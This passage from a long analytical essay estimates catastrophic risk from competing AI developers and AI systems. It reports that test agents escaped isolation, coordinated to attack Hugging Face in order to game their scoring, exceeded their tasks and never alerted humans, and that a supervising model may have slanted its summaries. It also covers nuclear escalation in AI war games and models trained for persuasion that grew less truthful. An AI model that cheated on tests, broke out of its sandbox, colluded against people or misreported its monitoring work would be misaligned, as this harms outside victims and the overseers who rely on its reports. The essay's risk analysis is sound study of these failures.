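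The side that fears sabotage could also start the escalation. Arnold describes its reasoning: they will attack if they think we are close, so we must attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their models. They blame the race for this danger, and they are probably right, but the danger still belongs in h for anyone who chooses the race.

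MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to detect than a research breakthrough. But such an agreement would hold back advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits, so it amounts to calling off the race.

### AI systems playing leaders in a crisis

If AI systems advise governments, or eventually act for them, the rivals' behaviour will depend partly on how those systems handle a crisis. Payne, of King's College London, had AI models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The three models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which all now have successors. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

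On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The thirty options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that escalated them further, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

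At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

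GPT-5.2 changed most when it had a deadline. In open-ended games, it was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models. In games with a time limit, it won 75 per cent, and the highest level it typically escalated to rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic attack. In one timed game, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, when Gemini was predicting a conventional attack. A country about to lose a race to superintelligence faces a similar deadline.

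Escalation also depended on which model was playing. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

The game's rules explain part of the violence. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and enough territory won the game. Making concessions was therefore bad play, and launching nuclear weapons killed nobody. Human players also do things in games that they would never do in office. The game can show that a model restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another, and that opponents misread accidents, but we can't use it to estimate how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war.

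Other tests give very different numbers. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 crisis and arms-control scenarios, varied the countries and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

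Repeated decisions account for some of the difference from Payne's results. One of his games contained about thirty decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 44 per cent of such games would include nuclear use.

The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that even the language a model reasoned in could change its decision. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate, with thirty runs for each condition. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason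 in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

Touchent's game in effect gives one side a nuclear monopoly, and GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every condition. In Payne's games, where the opponent could hit back, the same model never deliberately chose all-out war. This fits Basu's view that rivals restrain each other. But the two games differ in many other ways, and Touchent designed his so that launching was always the best move.

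Comparing models with people is more useful than looking at raw launch rates, because the stakes in a war game are unreal for both. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game about the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That is a modest reason to raise h if governments rely heavily on AI advice. The instability of the models' answers is another, since a leader who asks once will see one confident answer and won't know that a second run might have given the opposite one.

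### Two rivals or many

Most of this evidence concerns rivalries between two sides. Kenneth Waltz thought that two great powers were safer than several because each knows who its enemy is, watches it closely and depends little on allies. With more powers, there are more relationships to misjudge. Two rivals form one pair, five form ten pairs and ten form 45. If every pair had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of going to war each year, the yearly chance of at least one war would be 0.2 per cent with two rivals, 2 per cent with five and 8.6 per cent with ten.

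Alliances can also spread a war beyond the two states that started it. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were all at war. When alliances keep shifting, a state may attack because it wrongly expects its victim's allies to stay out.

With AI, it may also be hard to tell who attacked. If only two countries can sabotage a leading laboratory, the victim knows whom to blame. If ten can, one of them might attack in a way that makes two others fight. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the fear of sabotage deters anyway. But a victim that wants to retaliate may choose the wrong target.

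The opposite argument is that having many rivals makes everyone more careful. An attacker that exhausts itself beating one opponent is left vulnerable to the others. Bystanders can mediate, or join whichever side is in danger. In the 1960s the political scientists Karl Deutsch and David Singer added that a state with many rivals can give each of them only part of its attention, so any one quarrel is less likely to build into a war.

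Rivals would have to be much more cautious to make up for the extra pairs. Suppose each rival divides its attention equally among the others, and the risk in each pair falls in proportion to that attention. With n rivals, each pair then has 1/(n − 1) of the risk that two rivals alone would have. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total risk is still about n/2 times as high as with two rivals, or about five times as high with ten.

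Most pairs of powers aren't hostile. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, but these include allies such as Britain and France, so it is better to count the pairs with a serious dispute than the number of powers. A war between two of ten rivals is less likely to destroy everyone than a war between the only two, provided that the others stay out. So more rivals probably mean more wars, each less likely to be a catastrophe. Pandemic weapons would remove much of that advantage, because a pathogen would spread beyond the countries at war.

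### The part of h that comes from war

A rough estimate needs only two numbers, the yearly chance of a major war between the rivals and the chance that such a war is a catastrophe. The second is needed because even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could govern themselves. The inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | Chance of major war each year | Chance that it is a catastrophe | Contribution to h | Risk over 50 years |
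|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence works about as well as it has since 1949 | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 2 per cent |
| AI makes capabilities harder to see and decisions faster | 3 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 14 per cent |
| First strikes can also succeed, and new weapons are deadlier | 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 1 per cent | 39 per cent |

The nuclear record supports only the first figure in the top row. The other figures depend on how much AI weakens the conditions for deterrence, and the ability of weapons to survive a first strike should matter most. If a state's submarines stay hidden, it can doubt its intelligence reports and wait. If they don't, waiting becomes dangerous, so better hotlines and clearer red lines will help less.

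The risk should be highest while one side is catching up or pulling away. Someone who expects a tense decade followed by a stable balance should therefore use a higher risk estimate for the first ten years and a lower one afterwards.

Deterrence depends on opponents having cities and governments to lose. It protects much less against a small group that nobody can identify or that doesn't care whether it survives.

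## Judge whether a careful majority can contain a dangerous few

Suppose 1,000 people and groups could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. Each would probably go a lifetime without causing a catastrophe, but the chance that at least one of them causes one in a given year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent.

The same formula looks reassuring when applied to allies. If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with people, the chance that at least one of ten is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single AI.

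The first sum assumes that a single attacker succeeds whatever the other 999 do, while the second assumes that a single aligned AI can protect people from nine others. These assumptions can't both hold for the same kind of conflict, so an estimate of h has to consider how often dangerous actors appear and how often the rest can stop them.

### What the sums leave out

Together, the 1,000 actors average one attempt a year. If everyone else stops 99 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through in a year falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. If ten times as many people gain the same ability, the rest must stop 99.9 per cent of attempts to keep the risk at 1 per cent. Wider access is therefore safe only if defences improve as fast as the number of attempts grows.

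The dangerous few may mean well. If 1,000 laboratories consider the same risky experiment and 999 decide against it, the one that most underestimates the danger will go ahead.

Both calculations also treat the actors as independent. If the 1,000 actors were copies of one AI model and always behaved alike, the yearly chance of an attack would be only 0.1 per cent. But any attack would come from all 1,000 at once, leaving no careful majority to stop it. If ten AIs are always aligned or misaligned together, the chance that at least one is aligned stays at 10 per cent. If the ten are equally likely to be independent or all alike, that chance is 38 per cent.

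### The hope that some AIs would side with people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AIs to one mainly because they expect some of them to be allies. They imagine that 10 per cent of AGIs turn out aligned, so people could face either a single superintelligence with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned or a large population in which about 10 per cent are. They choose the population because it would include "our aligned advocates". They add that even if most of the AIs were misaligned, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

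A larger population of AIs makes the share that is aligned more predictable, but this helps people only if that share is large enough to keep them safe. Suppose each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If people are safe when at least 5 per cent of AIs are aligned, a hundred AIs give them a 98 per cent chance of safety. If at least a third must be aligned, the chance is 1.3 per cent with ten AIs and almost zero with a hundred, so people would be safer relying on a single AI, which gives them a 10 per cent chance.

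Having many AIs is much more attractive if each one is probably aligned. If each of ten independent AIs has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that most of them are. So the argument works best when developers have mostly solved alignment and need protection against occasional failures. It is weakest in the case Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use to introduce it, where nine AIs in ten are misaligned, unless a small minority can protect people against a large majority.

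The comparison with small states also has a limit. Small states have influence because they have something larger ones want, such as a vote or a harbour. At first, people would own the power stations and chip factories that AIs depend on. If AIs could later run and defend these without human help, a coalition of misaligned AIs would have little reason to include people. Even with many AI allies, people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

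### How alike the models are

Competing developers train their models on much of the same public text and copy one another's methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If every question had three equally likely wrong answers, independent models would do so a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

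*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. As models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike. The paper focuses mainly on AI models that supervise other AI models. A supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks will miss those mistakes.

The 65 per cent figure for ten independent AIs is probably too optimistic, because similar data and methods could plausibly produce similar aims as well as similar mistakes. Shared wrong answers on a test don't show that models share bad aims, though, and two models with the same mistaken belief about chemistry might treat people very differently. Some of the similarity may also be harmless, since good models get the easy questions right and their remaining errors may be concentrated on misleading questions.

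Naam would like the whole industry to use "each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". This would work better if the AIs differed in ways that matter for safety, which AIs from different companies may not. A government could require the AI that monitors a power grid to come from a different developer than the AI that runs it. It could then test whether the two make different mistakes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

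In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

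The investigators found no plan to harm humanity. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Over a few days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some became coordinators who assigned work to others. Several risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The investigators noticed no agents that took the benefits of the shared work while leaving the work to others.

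Of the 533 agents that had been using the shared channel for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One explained its decision to continue with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". The report describes one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another that vetoed a plan to email an outside researcher. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but the investigators found none that did.

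If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. None did, so each agent's chance was probably much lower, or the agents' choices were strongly correlated. Either explanation weakens the hope that a few dissenters will protect people. The agents that stayed out of the attack don't seem to have helped Hugging Face either, and an aligned minority that only abstains gives people little help.

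The agents in the attack weren't typical, however. They were a small share of those OpenAI launched, and many had found the shared channel while looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, so they may have treated messages from their peers as instructions. Some agents thought about reporting the attack but decided that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. A few might have reported it if they'd had an obvious way to reach a human.

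The investigation also ran into the problem of using AI to supervise similar AI. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

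### Whether AIs from different developers would join forces

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two different models cooperated, but OpenAI had built both. The agents often understood very terse messages from one another, perhaps because they were nearly identical. The incident is strong evidence that many copies of a model shouldn't count as many independent actors, but only weak evidence about what OpenAI's agents would do alongside agents from Anthropic or Google.

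The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents have also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. This suggests that current training methods, whichever company uses them, tend to produce agents that cheat. But several AIs can each cheat without helping one another.

During the attack, a model from another developer helped the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Fortune (2026) identifies its developer as the Chinese company Z.ai. With AI help, Hugging Face did in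 hours what would usually take days.

This is roughly what supporters of a plural world hope for. OpenAI also credits Hugging Face's staff and their AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity. But GLM-5.2 was a tool that people had directed at a set of records, and the published accounts describe no attempt by the attackers to recruit it. The defence also had some luck, because a large fraction of the attacking agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running the day before Hugging Face shut out the rest. The investigators don't know why those agents stopped.

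Misaligned AIs with different aims would have trouble forming a conspiracy. They would have to agree on how to share power afterwards, and any of them might do better by revealing the plot to humans in return for protection. If each member had an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing it, a group of ten would keep the secret 60 per cent of the time, and a group of a hundred less than 1 per cent of the time.

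AIs may also be able to make more credible promises than people can. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes programs that read each other's code to check in advance whether the other will keep an agreement. It proposes that personal AI assistants use this method to help people cooperate, but misaligned AIs could also use it to cooperate against people.

We could learn much more from experiments than from the incident. Researchers could place models from several developers in one simulated company, give some of them a reason to cheat together, and count how many join, refuse or report the others. They would need to vary whether the models are rewarded for reporting and whether they have an easy way to do it. Until there are good results, it seems reasonable to treat AIs from different developers as partly independent and copies of the same AI as hardly independent.

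### Software, biological weapons and drones

The lag-attack-defence model is about whether one leader can strike before its rivals are ready. When thousands of actors have dangerous abilities, someone may always be trying to attack, so safety depends on the share of attempts that defenders can stop in the long run. That share varies greatly with the kind of attack.

A careful majority can use its greater computing power to search for flaws in software. Once one defender finds a flaw, the software's maker can send a fix to a billion devices. Naam expects software to favour defenders in the long run but thinks intrusions will get worse first, because attackers adapt quickly. He also points out that many current attackers get around the safeguards of closed commercial models, so keeping model weights secret would not stop them.

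Better design can limit the damage when a defence fails. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core mathematically proven to keep its components isolated, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically gain control of the others. Autonomous systems protected by seL4 withstood a hacking challenge from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But most hospitals and water companies use older systems that would take years to replace. An attack on those systems could kill many people, though it would rarely cause a catastrophe by itself. The greater danger is that rogue AIs would use software attacks to gain money, computing power or weapons.

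A pathogen used as a weapon spreads from person to person, but people have to make and deliver most of the defences against it, including every dose of vaccine. If infections double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. If clean indoor air and masks slow the doubling time to ten days, one case becomes about a thousand in the same period. Regulators authorised the first fully tested covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was very fast by past standards. Defences that work against many pathogens therefore need to be in place before an attack.

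Biological attacks are also hard to carry out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. It then turned to nerve gas, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. AI might help a similar group avoid Aum's mistakes, but the group would still need materials and a laboratory, so governments can check who orders synthetic DNA even if they can't control every AI model. Millions of well-meaning people with AI assistants can't take back a pathogen after its release, so the majority's advantage is mostly in preparing beforehand.

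Drones don't copy themselves, and an attacker needs roughly twice as many to do twice the damage. But they are cheap, and navies have fired missiles costing about $2 million at drones worth a small fraction of that. A defence that stops 95 per cent of drones still lets five in a hundred through, which is enough to kill a head of government. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia and damaged bombers at air bases thousands of kilometres from the front.

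A small group could use drones to assassinate leaders and perhaps start a war. But it would need enormous numbers of them to kill most of humanity, and factories on that scale are hard to hide, so drones add little to the direct risk from small groups. They would be much more dangerous if an AI or a government controlled the factories.

### Watching everyone or defending everyone

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if some technology gave every small group overwhelming power to destroy. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large industry, but people didn't know this before they understood the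 physics. If anyone had been able to make such a weapon in a kitchen, civilisation might not have survived the discovery.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this as a world where governments can't reliably prevent crimes, no global body can enforce cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy everything if they could. He considers several remedies, including halting dangerous research. He examines constant surveillance of everybody, with AI helping to screen the recordings, as the remedy for a weapon that anyone can make.

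Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and doesn't recommend building such a system now. His threshold for devastation includes the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which is well short of a catastrophe as defined here. A world could therefore be vulnerable in his sense and still have a fairly low h. Surveillance that could stop any of eight billion people would come close to creating a singleton. It might lower the danger from small groups, but everyone would face the danger r from whoever controlled it.

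Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a less intrusive answer in a November 2023 essay. His idea, defensive acceleration, is to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to prefer those that don't need a central controller. Examples include air filtration, early detection of new diseases and software with mathematical proofs of its security. A society with these defences could tolerate a larger number of dangerous people without watching everyone.

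Bostrom and Buterin disagree mainly about whether good defences will be available in time. Defensive acceleration can't deal with every black ball, since no filter would help against a nuclear weapon made in a kitchen. It looks much more promising against pandemics, where the defences are known and the problem is mostly paying for them. In case defences come too late, Buterin suggested in January 2025 building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. This would require international control over a great deal of hardware, so even his decentralised plan may need some central control as a last resort.

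Naam is more worried about the people who would control AI. He groups AI with the printing press and the internet rather than with nuclear weapons. In his interview, he read out a papal decree of 1501 which warned that printing could spread serious evils and concluded that the Church must control the presses. Naam thinks the pope was right to be afraid, but only for the Church. He accepts that AI will cause damage, as every technology has, but argues that the proposed controls themselves increase the risk of totalitarianism.

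The history of printing is a good reason to distrust rulers who want to restrict knowledge. It is less useful for judging how much harm a few AI users can do, because a printing press couldn't guide readers through an attack step by step or carry one out for them.

Naam would change his mind if an AI model threatened extinction "by itself". On a strict reading, a model that helped a terrorist to cause a pandemic wouldn't meet that condition, because the terrorist would still have needed a laboratory. The Hugging Face attack is a clearer case of AIs acting without a human attacker, but it came nowhere near threatening extinction. Naam gave the interview after the attack and still favoured broad access.

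A more useful test is whether wider access to a particular ability helps attackers more than defenders, whether or not the AI acts alone. The answer could differ between fields. The programmer Willison considers the Hugging Face incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. In biology, a filter that sometimes blocks an honest researcher may be worth the inconvenience, because failing to block an attacker could start a pandemic.

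Restricting only the leading laboratories would also leave many models unrestricted. RAND warns that open-weight models and millions of AI agents are already widespread and largely uncontrolled, and that together they can do things that no single model can. Nobody can recall these models, but a developer can give defenders a new model a few months before everyone else so that they can find and repair weaknesses first. This works well for software but less well for biology, where a few months is too short to put air filters in most buildings.

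### The part of h that comes from small groups and rogue AIs

For each kind of attack, the yearly risk of catastrophe is roughly the number of serious attempts a year, multiplied by the share that get past all defences and by the chance that a successful attack becomes a catastrophe. This approximation is good as long as the risk is small. The inputs in this table are illustrative. An average of 0.02 attempts a year means one every fifty years.

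| Threat | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Chance that a success is a catastrophe | Contribution to h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | 1,000 | 10 per cent | 1 in a million | 0.01 per cent |
| Drone attacks | 100 | 50 per cent | 1 in a million | 0.005 per cent |
| Biological attacks, few people able | 0.1 | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| Biological attacks, many people able | 10 | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
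| Biological attacks, many people able, strong defences | 10 | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| Rogue AIs, other AIs help people | 0.02 | 5 per cent | 100 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Rogue AIs, other AIs share the flaw | 0.02 | 50 per cent | 100 per cent | 1 per cent |

In the biological rows, wider access raises the number of attempts a hundredfold, so defences have to be a hundred times better to cancel the increase. The last two rows have the same number of attempts, but the risk is ten times as high if the other AIs fail in the same way. Better evidence on biological defences and on cooperation between different developers' AIs would therefore improve the estimate most.

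With strong biological defences and AIs that help people, the contributions add up to about 0.13 per cent a year, or 6 per cent over fifty years. With wide access, weak defences and AIs that share a flaw, the total is about 2 per cent a year, or 64 per cent over fifty years. These figures exclude the risk of war between major powers. The lower estimate assumes that governments and companies pay for defences and for AIs that really differ from one another, but competitors may prefer to spend the money on getting ahead.

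## Judge what competition does to the competitors

Competition can end in catastrophe even if nobody starts a war and nobody wins. Developers may release dangerous systems because careful work would make them fall behind. People may also hand their part in running companies and governments to AI, because rivals that have already done so are faster. Careless development could do its damage within months of a breakthrough, while handing over control would probably take decades.

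### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner that chose a safety of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

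Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. If the stronger team chose a safety of 0.5, it would score 0.4, and the weaker team would beat it by choosing a safety of 0.1, because it prefers a 10 per cent chance of success to certain defeat. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, so that the weaker team could only tie by taking no precautions. The stronger team wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If its lead were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the chance would be 95 per cent. With the original lead of 0.3 but an enmity of 0.5, the weaker team would mind defeat less, and the stronger team could keep its safety at 0.6.

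A close race is therefore the most dangerous kind in this model. But closeness also lowers c, because a leader with a small lead would find it harder to overpower everyone. Anyone who lowers their estimate of c for this reason should also expect the leading developers to cut more corners.

Teams may know less than this. If no team knows even its own capability, each of n teams expects to win with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds d to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

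s = µ / (e × n),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The table gives the chance of disaster for an enmity of 1, using the paper's formulas for each level of knowledge.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
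| Nobody's capability | 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 0 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Only its own | 67 per cent | 83 per cent | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Everyone's | 67 per cent | 83 per cent | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

When µ is higher, teams differ more in ability, so cutting corners is less likely to change who wins. Knowing about capabilities adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes desperate risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and differ greatly, because a larger field is more likely to include a very able team that can win safely. In such a race, with µ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

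The model leaves out any commercial reward for being careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the incentives. A bank won't buy an AI system that leaks its customers' data, even if no authority forbids it. Liability only works if a court can make the developer pay. Customer choice and liability don't protect much against a rare catastrophe, since customers can only avoid failures they have seen before, and nobody can sue if the failure kills everyone.

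### When rivals can respond to each other

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can slow down and see whether the others follow. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The disaster would end both firms' profits for good. If the danger is low compared with the profits, both firms race. If it is high, a firm does better to hold back, even if it cares only about its own profit. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

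The two models lead to opposite conclusions about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds that when firms can't tell clearly whether a rival has stopped, each may continue in the hope that the other will stop first. Developers watch one another for years, so the newer models seem more realistic, and openness is probably the better policy. The older result might still apply in the final stage of a race, when there is no time left to respond.

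Firms in these newer models also know how great the danger is, but a real firm that wrongly thinks the danger is low will race anyway.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative figures for how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe. It borrows a scenario in which three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. It calculates that a common rule, chosen to serve the laboratories' joint interest, would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. The laboratories race because each counts only part of the danger it creates and because arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the commercial prize, and each races harder when there are more of them.

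That large benefit from waiting depends on how quickly people learn to make AI safe. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate removes almost two-thirds of the remaining danger. If researchers could learn little until they had the stronger models to study, waiting would achieve much less. Gan also finds that the race would slow to the common pace if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. This supports spreading the technology widely, although he acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete.

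### Restraint and carelessness in 2026

Several developers paused some of their work in 2026 while still competing. A team in the 2013 model would never do this with a rival close behind, but Fudenberg and Koh's model can explain it if the danger had begun to look high to all the developers. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that by September AI systems from several laboratories had independently attacked outsiders' computers, and that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown in the same week.

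The same report contains evidence for the older model. Amodei came close to admitting that the summer's hacking incidents were avoidable. In one case, a contractor told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation but left them connected to the internet. Amodei wrote that a slower pace would free resources for "operational excellence", which suggests that the fast pace had been diverting those resources.

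Critics doubted the laboratories' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that laboratories that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval. Amodei replied that a collective slowdown would need at least a waiver from competition law, since the authorities could otherwise treat it as collusion. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so Sacks is right that a laboratory may act alone but overestimates the effect. Gan also notes that the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

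A developer gives up little by pausing briefly after an accident, especially if its rivals are under the same scrutiny. Letting a rival overtake it rather than releasing a system it considered unsafe would be much stronger evidence of caution. Outsiders could also track how long each developer tests a finished model before release, and whether that time shrinks when a rival is about to launch.

Ordinary people also seem to respond to their rivals more than to the size of a risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants raced each other. In every round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to a limit of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.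 Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players took about as many risks when the limit was 90 per cent as when it was 60. They were more likely to play unsafely when they were behind, and after their rival had done so.

Fernández Domingos and Han found these last patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment. The setback in the experiment also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hit everyone. If the patterns are real, though, caution can spread between competitors as recklessness can, and a developer's pause may matter partly as an example to the others.

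### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Developers' restraint doesn't determine what their customers do with the models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another AI model played twenty people with different life stories, who compared two versions of each text and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions most of the audience preferred. In their more successful method, text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate AI model checked the resulting texts for falsehoods and other harms.

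The table shows how often the writers trained with text feedback beat their untrained versions, and how many of their texts contained misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task and model | Contests won | False texts before training | False texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
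| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 per cent | 5.7 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 per cent | 5.1 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 per cent | 1.7 per cent | 4.8 per cent |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 per cent | 7.8 per cent | 5.5 per cent |

In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone and the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The most striking figure in the paper's summary, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 false posts in a hundred. Some of the summary's other figures pair a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another, which makes the trade-off between gain and harm look neater than it was.

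The link between winning and lying is also weak. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in wins, while Llama's posts won more often and became more accurate. These comparisons are with untrained models, so some of the change may come from further training of any kind rather than from competition. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but this doesn't show whether the false claims persuaded them.

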